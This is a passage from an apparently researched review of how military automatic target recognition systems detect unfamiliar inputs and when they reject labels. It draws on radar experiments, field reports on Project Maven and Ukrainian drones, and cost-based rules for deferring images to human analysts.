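| Measured, about 30° | 87.7% | 26.3% | 95.6% | 80.7% |
| Household objects | 100% | – | 100% | – |
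| Random noise | 100% | – | 100% | – |

The simulated images without noise are the clearest example of harmless covariate shift. Model A labelled almost all of them correctly, but the detector flagged two thirds. Removing the noise probably changed the features a great deal without making the vehicles harder to recognise. The detector flagged fewer of the measured images near the training angle, but Model A mislabelled many more of them.

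At 30°, the detector flagged more images for model D than for model A, although model D was three times as accurate. An operator who turned off the recogniser whenever most images were flagged would have been right to do so with model A but wrong with model D. Across all 50 networks, average accuracy at 30° ranged from 11% to 96%. The test set has only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the range is far too wide for the small sample alone to explain.

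Rainey and colleagues conclude that the flags are not a good proxy for performance. The table supports this for comparisons between whole datasets, and so do the correlations between flags and accuracy across networks. On measured images near the training angle, networks with fewer flags tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.01), which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was not statistically significant on any other dataset, and at 30° it was 0.02.

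The conclusion is too strong for individual images. Among measured images near the training angle, all four networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on the rest. Model D labelled 77.8% of its 432 flagged images correctly and 91.7% of the other 913. Rejecting the flagged images would have removed 96 of its 172 mistakes, along with 336 correct labels. As a failure detector with two possible scores, the flag has an AUROC of about 64%, which is weak but clearly better than chance.

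At 30°, too few images went unflagged for a reliable comparison with the flagged ones. Model D left five unflagged and labelled them all correctly. Model B left 13 unflagged and was slightly less accurate on them than on the flagged images. A threshold suited to 30° might have sorted the images better, but the results use the same 1% threshold throughout.

The experiment gives little evidence about confusers, because its only unseen classes were random noise and greyscale studio photographs of household objects. The detector flagged all of these, as almost any detector should. It also flagged between 82% and 96% of the known vehicles at 30°, so at this threshold it barely distinguished a familiar tank at a new angle from a photograph of a household object. The experiment does not show whether the detector would have flagged a tank of an unseen type at the training angle.

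One response is to compute a separate score for each purpose. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) combines rejecting new classes with estimating how reliable each prediction is, and reports better results than other methods on two datasets. Applied to the Rainey experiment, such a system could report that a vehicle at 30° looks unusual but that its label is probably still right.

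### Confusers when the library is simulated

When a library is built from simulated images, real images of even the listed vehicles differ from it, so a detector has to distinguish unlisted vehicles from listed ones that also look unfamiliar. Air Force researchers have worked on this problem for several years. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, used SAMPLE to test a version of outlier exposure in which they altered the example outliers to make them harder for the network, then trained it to stay unsure about them. They report that this nearly doubled detection performance over the baseline in key settings, and that it worked especially well with only simulated training images. In 2024, Hill used Gaussian mixture models to look for unfamiliar inputs in SAMPLE+, which adds MSTAR vehicles to SAMPLE.

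Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) give the most detailed results on SAMPLE+ in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*. They divided the vehicles into ten targets, three confusers for training, and others that appeared only in the test. They trained on simulated images, with up to 250 measured ones added, and tested only on measured images.

Their detector uses the length of the feature vector z as its score. Training adds a penalty to the usual loss:

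- for a target, max(50 − ‖z‖, 0)²
- for a training confuser, ‖z‖²

A target whose feature vector has a length of 30 adds 400 to the penalty, and a confuser with the same length adds 900. The network therefore learns to give targets long feature vectors and confusers short ones. The hope is that new confusers will also get short ones. Flynn and colleagues trained 25 networks for each amount of measured data and compared a single network with the average of all 25.

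| Training images | Networks | AUROC, targets against new confusers | Targets labelled correctly | Accuracy with rejection included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated only | 1 | 82.3% | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| Simulated only | 25 | 79.7% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| Simulated and 250 measured | 1 | 91.2% | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| Simulated and 250 measured | 25 | 95.2% | 92.2% | 74.0% |

The network in the first row has a respectable AUROC, but it mislabelled more than half of the targets, which AUROC does not measure. If a study had reported only rejection, this system would have looked nearly as good as Inkawhich's, even though most of the target labels it gave the user would probably have been wrong.

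Adding 250 measured images improved both results by much more than adding 24 networks did. With simulated images alone, averaging the networks made both results worse, probably because they made the same errors. More computing power was therefore a poor substitute for real data here, contrary to Flynn and colleagues' hopes. Adding networks helped once some measured images were available.

Even with measured images and 25 networks, accuracy was only 74% when the score included rejection. Training another small network to combine the 25 outputs, instead of averaging them, raised accuracy to 76%, the best result in the study. Flynn and colleagues attributed much of the loss to confusers that passed the threshold and were labelled as one of just two of the ten targets. In Shaya's partial-library experiment, too, objects that the training data covered badly were misclassified as classes that it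 covered well.

This design has an advantage over Inkawhich's score plot because the known and unseen vehicles underwent the same change from simulated to measured images, as they would in use. An AUROC of 82% without any measured training images suggests that known and unseen vehicles can remain fairly separable after a shared change, even when the classifier has largely failed. That is encouraging for setting a separate threshold at each viewing angle. But the change from simulated to measured images is not a change of viewing angle, and Flynn and colleagues had three real vehicle types to train on as confusers.

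### Infrared and visible-light tests

Researchers have tested rejection of unseen vehicles in infrared images for at least a decade. In *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images*, Scherreik and Rigling (2015) sorted vehicles in forward-looking infrared images into wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks, and held out one or more of these classes from training. Most of the recent results come from DSIAC, a US Army collection of infrared and visible-light images of military and civilian vehicles.

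Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, add a second network to an existing classifier. The second network learns to output one for the correct class and zero for the others. For each class, the method measures how many standard deviations the second network's output is from its usual value and multiplies that number by the classifier's probability. The existing classifier is unchanged, so its accuracy doesn't fall.

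| Known vehicles | Unseen vehicles | AUROC of SCOUR | Best of three rival methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven types, mostly armoured | T-72, ZSU-23/4, pickup and SUV | 90% | 80% |
| Tracked | Wheeled | 79% | 67% |
| Wheeled | Tracked | 87% | 80% |

Swapping the known and unseen groups changed the result, as it did in the radar tests by Lee and Kim, but by much less. A better classifier didn't guarantee better rejection. When Cuellar and colleagues switched to a ResNet-18 network in the first test, accuracy on the known vehicles rose by one point, but the AUROC fell from 90% to 82%.

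Safaei and colleagues used the same collection to study the effect of distance, testing five known and three unseen vehicle types at several ranges. Their method trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known type. The main classifier picks the most likely type, and the yes-or-no classifier for that type then accepts or rejects the label.

| Range | AUROC, visible light | AUROC, infrared |
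| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 m | 98.6% | 96.3% |
| 2,000 m | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| 3,000 m | 92.0% | 87.5% |
| All three together | 94.9% | 92.9% |

Rejection got harder at 3,000 metres, probably because the vehicles covered fewer pixels and lost the details that distinguish one type from another. Results there also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points in infrared. The networks seem to have been trained and tested at the same range, so the added difficulty comes from poorer images rather than unfamiliar ones.

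The two teams' figures are hard to compare, even though both teams used the same collection. A softmax threshold reached 92% in infrared in the combined test by Safaei and colleagues, while an improved version reached only 80% in the first test by Cuellar and colleagues. The teams split the vehicles differently, and one used images 224 pixels wide while the other used images 32 pixels wide. Images 32 pixels wide may lose much of the detail that separates similar vehicles.

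Visible-light work on targets has a similar gap. *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data* (2024) applies an open-set method to a classifier that separates ships from clutter in satellite images, but its stated focus is objects missing from the training data. No published infrared or visible-light study of military targets seems to test a detector on both unseen classes and a deliberate change of conditions. The DSIAC data would allow such a test, since a network trained at 1,000 metres could be tested on both known and unseen vehicles at 3,000 metres.

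## Reports from military trials and fielded systems

Public reports from military trials describe large losses of accuracy like those in the radar experiments. Most of the trials changed several things at once, so they are weak evidence about which kind of change caused a failure. None of the reports gives scores from an out-of-distribution detector, so they can't show whether rejection would have caught the failure. But they cover snow, battle damage and camouflage, which the public radar datasets leave out.

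### The US Air Force missile test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an intelligence official on the US Air Force staff, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, in the news site Defense One, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for multiple missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second set, but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

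The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, though the article calls this a "subtle tweak". All three changes are covariate shift if the missiles were of the same type, which Simpson didn't specify. If the "multiple missiles" included other types, some images may have shown new classes.

The 25% is hard to interpret without knowing the task. If the software had to answer "missile" or "no missile" on equal numbers of each, guessing would score 50%. If it had to find missiles in large scenes, guessing would score close to zero.

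The 90% could mean two things. The software may have been highly confident in 90 of every 100 answers. Only 25 of the 100 were right, so at least 65 of the confident answers were wrong, and a threshold at that level would have caught at most 10 of the 75 errors. Or its average confidence may have been 90%, in which case a higher threshold might have worked. For example, if wrong answers had a confidence of 88% and right ones 96%, the average would be 90% (0.75 × 88% + 0.25 × 96%), and a threshold of 92% would separate them perfectly. But if every answer had a confidence of 90%, no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. The test shows that the software was badly overconfident, but it does not show that its scores were useless for detecting failures.

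Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The article also cites the researcher Missy Cummings, who traces such failures to training sets with too many images from one vantage point. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead images of a missile but very few from other angles.

### Maven's accuracy figures

Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video. Its recognition software now feeds the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that combines many sources of intelligence and helps commanders select and strike targets. The most widely repeated accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to a 2026 Air Force Times report of those figures, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy drops below 30% in adverse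 conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

This is covariate shift if the same kinds of objects appeared in good and bad conditions, but the account doesn't name the objects or give the number of images. It also doesn't give the analysts' accuracy in bad conditions, so some of the drop may come from images that nobody could have read. It is also unclear whether the 60% includes the images taken in bad conditions. If it does, and Maven scored 30% on those images and they made up a fifth of the total, it scored 67.5% on the rest.

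The 84% figure for humans is also uncertain. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Maven, told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no human baseline. The figure may come from a later or narrower test.

The accuracy reported for Maven's first trials depends heavily on what counts as correct. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes Maven's debut in late 2017 as the US military's first use of an advanced AI system on the battlefield. A few days into a trial in the Middle East, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time, and after just over a week and several updates, about 80% of the time. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong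 in the early deployment in Somalia.

The two deployments may have gone differently, but both figures could also describe the same performance. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 90 rocks and bushes as vehicles. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 53% of its detections are wrong.

Newer public accounts mostly report speed. At a 2025 conference, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which then ran much of Maven, said that one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an exercise in which about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003-era cell with more than 2,000 staff, and adds that the system has improved dramatically since. Much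 of this gain could come from putting the work of eight or nine separate systems on one screen, even if recognition hadn't improved.

The newer evidence on recognition is less favourable. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce about 1,000 false detections, however many real targets the area contained.

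### Jungle, snow and sea spray

Maven's models learned mainly from video of deserts, and they often failed when the military used them elsewhere. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In that account, the class (people) was known and only the background was new. But Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too. If so, new classes may have caused some of the loss, and the published figures don't separate their effect from that of the new background.

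The failures in Ukraine in 2022 were an even greater mix of unseen classes and changed conditions. Manson told The Wire China that the models couldn't recognise tanks, distinguish tanks with their turrets blown off, or recognise objects in snow. Snow is a covariate shift, while a tank is a new class if the models had no label for it, but a known class with an unfamiliar appearance if the label was "vehicle". A tank without its turret still belongs to the tank class, but assessing battle damage requires a separate label for destroyed tanks.

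The Maven team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the models. Detection scores, which had dropped to between 10% and 30%, began to rise. The new images showed both tanks and Ukrainian terrain, so we can't tell from the recovery which had been missing from the earlier training data. If most of the images came from one column of vehicles, the models could also have learned to associate tanks with that road, as MSTAR classifiers learned to use the grass around the targets.

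A single accuracy figure for Maven also hides differences between models. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the team reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

IBTimes UK quotes General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, as saying that the new location in the 2017 deployment might have more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that had not appeared in some of the earlier videos. More scrub would change the background of known objects, and an animal may belong to a new class. Shanahan considered it essential to refine the software during the first five days.

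In a few cases, the conditions changed but the object clearly did not. The US military trained models to recognise Chinese warships and tested them on small drone boats. In an interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson says that spray on the lens sometimes stopped a model from tracking a vessel. The vessel itself had not changed, so this is the clearest public example of covariate shift in a military trial. No figure is available for how often it happened.

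Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes a similar case from the US Army. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather shifted. It still worked, and the developers quickly improved it for different weather conditions. Probasco doesn't mention any automatic warning of the problem.

### Camouflage in Ukraine

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones. In the Air Force Times article, he says that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because "they are all still camouflaged", but that it is effective in large offensives where targets are in the open. His remark is more credible because a drone maker has little commercial reason to understate what the technology can do. However, it reflects only one company's experience and comes without counts or a description of the software.

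The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* gives a higher figure. Its Avengers system detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in the video streams of a military platform. The two figures could both be right, because the ministry may count only equipment that people notice on video. If 40 of the 100 vehicles in an area are too well covered to be noticed, a system that finds 42 of the other 60 has a detection rate of 70% by that count, but has found only 42% of all the vehicles.

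The two sources may also be measuring different tasks. The Institute for the Study of War explains that "machine vision" on Russian and Ukrainian drones can mean memorising an image of a target and locking onto it as it moves. Such a drone may follow a vehicle without classifying it.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is more optimistic, stating that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but it adds that the models need constant updates with real data as the enemy adapts. Its figures also suggest that recognition range depends on conditions, with an average of about one kilometre in combat and up to two in optimal conditions.

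A tank under a net counts as a known target under changed conditions, because the net doesn't change the type of tank. But the image may no longer contain enough information to identify the type. Suppose a heavily covered T-72, a covered T-62 and a covered truck are equally common and produce the same image. Even a perfect classifier that has seen all three can name the type correctly only a third of the time. It could answer "tank" and be right two thirds of the time.

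The model may treat the covered tank as a new object, a different known vehicle or background. The last possibility probably explains most of the targets that Matviyuk's figure leaves out. If the first stage of an ATR system discards a covered vehicle as background, neither the classifier nor an OOD detector attached to it will score the vehicle. Matviyuk's estimate is therefore mainly evidence about finding targets and provides little evidence about rejection.

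A decoy raises the opposite problem, because it is a confuser even if its appearance is entirely familiar to the model.

How unfamiliar a camouflaged target is to a recognition system also depends on the training data. Pierson (2026), a former director of analysis at the NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that labels for identifying specific targets need continuous updates to reflect new variants, camouflage and environments. Pierson adds that knowing an object is a tank is often enough for intelligence analysis, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. A covered vehicle that is still recognisable as a tank could therefore be labelled well enough for analysis but not for targeting.

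### What the reports leave out

The table grades each report by how well it identifies the cause of a failure and how far its figures can be trusted.

| Report | What changed | Kind of change | Weight as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force missile test | Sensor, angle and number of missiles | Covariate shift, if the type of missile stayed the same | Fair for overconfidence, weak for the cause |
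| Maven in bad conditions | Weather or visibility | Covariate shift, if the objects stayed the same | Fair for the direction, weak for the size |
| Maven in the Philippines | Background, and possibly the objects | Unclear | Weak for either kind of change |
| Maven in Ukraine | Tanks, damage and snow | Probably both | Fair for the value of retraining, weak for the cause |
| Spray on a drone boat's lens | View of the same vessel | Covariate shift | Good for the cause, but no figure |
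| Camouflaged targets in Ukraine | Cover over the vehicle | Covariate shift by label | Weak, and mainly about finding targets |

None of these reports gives a sample size. If Simpson's 25% came from 3 correct answers out of 12, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 5% to 57%. With 100 correct answers out of 400, the range would be about 21% to 29%.

The reports also lack scores for individual images, which are needed to calculate AUROC or FPR@95. To separate the effects of new classes from those of changed conditions, a trial would need images of both listed and unlisted vehicles, each in familiar and changed conditions.

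Secrecy explains some of these gaps. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms also remains classified.

Strike outcomes are a poor substitute for data on recognition performance. The Air Force Times article that repeats Maven's accuracy figures is about the February 2026 US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but the people it cites blame outdated intelligence behind the target's coordinates, which is a different failure from software mislabelling an image.

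In 2024 the NGA announced a pilot scheme to accredit computer vision models under a standard evaluation framework (DefenseScoop, 2024). A common test would make models easier to compare, especially if it gave separate results for each condition and for objects outside the library. Pierson writes that there is still little military doctrine on handling confidence scores and uncertainty.

### Comparison with the radar experiments

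The field reports and the controlled radar results both show accuracy falling when conditions change. Simpson's 25% and Maven's 30% in the Philippines are close to the accuracy of Shaya's networks on new terrain and at the largest angle gaps, but this is probably a coincidence, since the sensors, the number of classes and perhaps the definition of accuracy differ.

The radar work also gives a reason not to generalise from the single failed program that Simpson described. The performance of Rainey and colleagues' 50 networks varied widely at a steep angle, so another program with the same training data as Simpson's might have done much better or worse.

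The missile test provides some evidence about confidence, which Shaya's experiments didn't measure. Although Simpson's account is ambiguous, it shows that a military recogniser can be wrong about most images and still assign high confidence to its answers. It doesn't show whether a distance score or another detector would have flagged those images. No public field report repeats Inkawhich's test of a single threshold on both kinds of change.

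## Whether a known target under changed conditions should be rejected

A system should reject a known target under changed conditions when the expected harm from a wrong label is greater than the harm from handing the image to an analyst. Applying this rule requires knowing the classifier's error rate under those conditions, which usually nobody has measured. Researchers and safety engineers therefore disagree about whether a detector should reject only new classes, whatever the classifier gets wrong, or everything outside the tested conditions.

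### Rejecting only new classes

Ahmed and Courville argued in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (2020) that a detector for an object recogniser should look for differences in what the object is. Yang and colleagues agree in their full-spectrum paper, arguing that rejecting inputs because conditions have changed contradicts the main goal of machine learning, generalising beyond the training data. In their chest X-ray test, for example, rejecting images from other hospitals would defeat the purpose of using the classifier at those hospitals.

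In ATR, this policy also keeps the meaning of a rejection clear. An analyst who receives a flagged image knows to look for a vehicle outside the library, and an engineer knows that the library may need a new class. If snow could also trigger the flag, someone would have to work out the cause of each rejection. On this view, a mislabelled T-72 in snow is a classifier error to be fixed with better data or training.

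No network in the tests by Shaya or by Liu and colleagues recognised most vehicles correctly on new terrain. Until engineers fix this, if a detector accepted every known vehicle there, most of the labels it passed on would be wrong.

### Rejecting whatever the classifier gets wrong

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao propose that a detector should accept an image x when the classifier's label f(x) matches the true label y, and reject it otherwise. It should therefore reject every new class, and accept a known object only if the classifier labels it correctly, whatever the conditions.

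Averly and Chao make failure detection the goal for every kind of input. The older field of selective classification lets a classifier decline familiar images when it is unsure. Later researchers added new classes to the problem, and Averly and Chao add changed conditions. They treat the simpler policies as special cases. Accepting every known object is right if the classifier never mislabels one, while rejecting every known object under changed conditions is right if the classifier mislabels all of those images and no ordinary ones.

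Their measurements show how far real classifiers are from both. The table compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a large version of CLIP. The detector thresholds the softmax score so that it accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier had mislabelled with high confidence.

| Images of known classes | ResNet-50: labelled correctly | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: labelled correctly | CLIP: accepted |
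| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 36.2% | 71.6% | 87.7% | 96.1% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 59.6% | 87.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 81.5% | 70.7% | 91.2% |

Rejecting every rendition would discard a correct label 88% of the time with CLIP, while accepting every rendition would pass on a wrong label 64% of the time with ResNet-50. Letting the detector decide also worked poorly. With ResNet-50, the detector accepted about 72 of every 100 renditions, but only 36 of the 100 had correct labels, so at least 35 were accepted with wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, it accepted 81.5% of the images, although every label was wrong.

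Averly and Chao compared five detectors: softmax, maximum logit, energy, ViM and GradNorm. Softmax was generally the best at separating correct labels from wrong ones, in both ordinary and changed conditions. For new classes, the best detector depended on the classifier. The hardest task was telling correctly labelled images in changed conditions from mislabelled images in ordinary conditions.

Errors were usually easier to detect in more accurate classifiers, so work on robustness often also helps rejection. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe. It was more accurate than many of the other networks, but its errors on ordinary images were harder to detect. Averly and Chao suspect that some training techniques make networks more overconfident.

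They also suggest a simple improvement, which is to set the threshold using only correctly labelled images. Engineers usually choose the threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar images, including the mislabelled ones. Mislabelled images tend to have lower scores, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the correctly labelled images is higher. It rejects more images from new classes, and most of the extra familiar images it rejects were mislabelled.

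Someone who wants to reject only new classes can object that, under this criterion, what counts as a correct rejection changes with every software update. The same T-72 in snow may deserve rejection with one network and acceptance with the next, and an engineer can no longer tell from a rejection what went wrong. Averly and Chao accept this dependence on the model and regard it as the point of their framework, since a user needs to know whether the label from the classifier in use is right.

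A harder problem is that the image may not determine whether the classifier's label is correct. If a T-72 and a T-62 under netting produce the same image and the classifier calls both a T-72, the framework requires the detector to accept the first and reject the second, but any score computed from the image will be the same for both. The detector can at most estimate the probability that the label is wrong.

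### Rejecting whatever lies outside the tested conditions

Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case, a documented argument that safety engineers use to show, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its claims hold only within the operational design domain, so nobody can assume that the safety guarantees apply outside it.

A traffic sign reader for European cars can be unprepared for a sign in different ways. The sign may be outside the system's domain, as a Chinese sign would be. It may be a rare European sign, which is inside the domain but may have too few examples in the training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the training images do contain. Similarly, an ATR system specified for winter use could have a library with almost no examples of targets in snow, so the fact that a condition is inside the specified domain doesn't guarantee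 that anyone has tested it.

The argument for discarding every label outside the tested conditions is that the error rate there is unknown, so no one can show that accepting a label is safe. A high confidence score isn't enough, because engineers established the score's reliability only under the tested conditions. ResNet-50's results on ImageNet-A show that such a score can be badly misleading. Hodge and colleagues don't say, however, that a system must discard all of these labels.

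A system that followed this policy strictly would reject most of its inputs, because real conditions seldom match those of the tests. It is also unclear which conditions count as tested. A test at 17° probably gives some evidence about performance at 18°, but someone has to decide how much. Four depression angles, five kinds of ground, four kinds of weather and three seasons make 240 combinations, so a library of ten vehicles would have 2,400 cases to test. Averly and Chao also object that rejecting correct labels is wasteful.

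Labelled tests would remove much of the disagreement. Once engineers have tested the system in snow, they know its error rate there, and those who wanted a robust classifier can see whether they have one. People would still disagree about how to treat conditions that no one has tested.

### The cost of a wrong label

Let e be the probability that a label is wrong, C the cost of accepting a wrong label, and D the cost of deferring to an analyst. Accepting the label costs eC on average and deferring costs D, so the system should accept when

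eC < D, or e < D / C

If a wrong label is 20 times as bad as a deferral, the system should accept labels with an error rate below 5%. In Rainey and colleagues' radar experiments, the same network had an error rate below 5% on one test set and above 5% on another.

| Known vehicles | Accuracy | Error rate | Average cost of accepting | Cost of deferring | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
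| Simulated images without the training noise | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.32 | 1 | Accept |
| Measured images at about 30° | 26.3% | 73.7% | 14.74 | 1 | Defer |

Both sets show covariate shift, and the detector in that study flagged most images in each. Following its flags would have incurred a high penalty in both cases. For every 1,000 images from the first set, it would defer 662, incurring a penalty of 662 plus any penalty for errors among the rest, while accepting all 1,000 would incur a penalty of 320. For every 1,000 from the second set, it would defer 877 and accept 123. If the accepted images were mislabelled as often as the others, the total penalty would be about 2,690, compared with 1,000 for deferring everything.

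The decision also depends on what the label is for. With these accuracies, the system should accept the first set unless an error is more than 62.5 times as harmful as a deferral, and the second only if an error is less than 1.36 times as harmful. An error that points a second camera at the wrong truck may do little harm. An error that contributes to a strike can be far more than 62 times as harmful as a deferral, so a label good enough for pointing the camera might still have to go to an analyst before a strike.

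Errors also differ among themselves. If the classifier answers k and the true class may be j, a fuller rule adds up the cost of each possible mistake:

average cost of accepting = Σⱼ P(j | x) C(k, j)

Suppose a target is labeled "T-72" with a 10% chance of error. If the only alternative is a T-62, and that mistake carries a loss of 2, the expected loss from accepting the label is 0.20 and it should be accepted. If there is instead an 8% chance that the target is a T-62 and a 2% chance that it is a civilian bus, and mistaking a bus for a T-72 carries a loss of 500, the expected loss is 10.16 and the label should be rejected. A detector that outputs only the 10% chance of error can't distinguish these cases.

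All of this depends on accuracies that Rainey and colleagues could calculate because they knew which vehicle each image showed, which a system in the field does not know. Testing also leaves some uncertainty. If a network makes no errors on n independent images, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The network must therefore classify about 60 images without an error to support an error rate below 5%, and about 3,000 to support one below 0.1%, which is the limit when an error is 1,000 times as bad as a deferral.

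The images must also be independent. Shaya notes that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so 60 images from one pass around one tank are much weaker evidence than 60 images of different tanks. Engineers also have to test the exact network they will use, because accuracy at 30° varied widely among Rainey and colleagues' 50 copies.

### Why one score cannot serve all three aims

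The table lists what an ideal detector would do under each policy if the tests had covered only the library vehicles on grass.

| Image and label | Reject only new classes | Reject wrong labels | Reject untested conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-72 on grass, labelled T-72 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| T-72 on grass, labelled BMP-2 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| T-72 in snow, labelled T-72 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
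| T-72 in snow, labelled BMP-2 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| T-62 on grass, labelled T-72 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A score that rejects wrong labels must rank a correctly labelled tank in snow above a mislabelled one on grass, but a score that rejects untested conditions such as snow must rank the tank on grass higher. No single score can do both, even with a separate threshold for each purpose.

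A score for new classes conflicts less with the other two. In principle, one ranking could put correct labels at the top, wrong labels for known vehicles in the middle and new vehicles at the bottom. A high threshold would then reject both wrong labels and new vehicles, and a lower one would reject only new vehicles. Existing scores don't produce that ranking, partly because they can treat a confident mistake on a T-62 like a correct answer. Li and colleagues also note that an image can be rare in the training distribution without coming from a different one. If 1% of the library's images show snow, a distance score may flag snowy images even though engineers have tested the system in snow.

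### Checking conditions, novelty and error separately

A system can instead run one check for each question.

| Check | Information used | What it can catch | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded conditions against the library | Sensor, depression angle, range, location, weather reports | Angles, sensors and weather that the library lacks | Anything the records leave out, including unlisted vehicles |
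| Novelty score | The image | Plainly different objects | Close look-alikes; it also flags many known vehicles under changed conditions |
| Error estimate | The classifier's outputs and labelled test results | Images that could show any of several known vehicles | Confident mistakes, especially under untested conditions |

Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the recogniser, which are efficient but share its weaknesses, from separate detectors wrapped around it. The check on recorded conditions is more independent than either because it doesn't use the image.

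Shaya proposes such a rule for radar. The system knows each image's depression angle, so it can compare that angle with the nearest library entry for each candidate class and defer to an analyst when the gap is large. This requires only existing records.

Shaya doesn't say how large a gap is too large, but we can set a limit by comparing the harm of an error with the harm of a deferral. Networks trained at a single angle mislabelled between 11% and 17% of held-out images at that angle. With a gap of 15°, the best network mislabelled 28%. If an error is five times as bad as a deferral, the break-even error rate is 20%, so the system should accept labels at the training angle and defer at every gap that Shaya tested. If an error is 20 times as bad, the system should defer even when the gap is zero. Networks with more training images would do better, so each system needs its own limits.

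The rule's success depends on which classes count as candidates. Suppose a system receives 1,000 images at 60°, split equally among 40 vehicle types, and its library has only 15° images for ten of those types. In Shaya's experiment, the network assigned 89.5% of images of such types to types that did have 60° images. At that rate, about 224 of the 250 images of the ten types would be mislabeled this way. If the system checks only the class the network chose, it finds no gap for those 224 images and accepts the wrong labels. Checking all 40 types would make it defer all 1,000 images, because ten of the types always lack 60° images.

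A practical version therefore needs a shortlist of plausible types. The network's ranking is a poor source for this shortlist, because the network has probably learned to rank the missing types low at that angle. Intelligence about which vehicles operate in the area may be a better source, although it would leave out a type that nobody expected.

Other important conditions don't appear in the sensor's records. The radar records its own direction but not which way the vehicle faces, and Liu and colleagues found large losses when the vehicle's heading changed. Maps can show that an image comes from woodland, but not that a branch covers the turret. A weather report describes a region and may miss snow on one hillside. The records also omit netting, damage, added equipment and decoys.

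The records can also be wrong. Among the causes of covariate shift, Hodge and colleagues list a software module that calculates the temperature in Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. In an infrared system, this mistake could make the records show a tested temperature on a freezing day. They also mention degraded sensor mountings that let the sensor vibrate, which would not show up in a log of angles.

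Running several checks wrongly stops more ordinary images than running one. If each of three independent checks wrongly stops 5% of ordinary images, together they stop 14%. Keeping the total at 5% means limiting each check to about 1.7%, and each check then misses more of the images it should stop.

The three checks may work better in sequence than if each could reject an image on its own. The system would first use the recorded conditions to find matching test results, which would provide a threshold for the novelty score and an error rate for the cost rule. If none match, the system has no measured error rate and could pass the image on with the label marked as untested. Averly and Chao also expect combining softmax with another detector, in sequence or in parallel, to work better than either alone, but they haven't tested this.

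### When analysts receive too many rejections

Studies of detectors usually assume that analysts can reliably handle the images a detector rejects. In the full-spectrum paper, for instance, rejected images are transferred to humans "for better handling". Whether analysts handle them better depends on how many they receive.

Changed conditions produce rejections in bursts, because fog or a new flight path affects every image at once. If a system produces 600 images an hour and an analyst can examine one a minute, a 5% rejection rate on an ordinary day gives the analyst 30 images an hour, or half an hour's work. At a 90% rejection rate, about what Rainey and colleagues' detector produced at 30°, the analyst would receive 540 images an hour, enough work for nine people.

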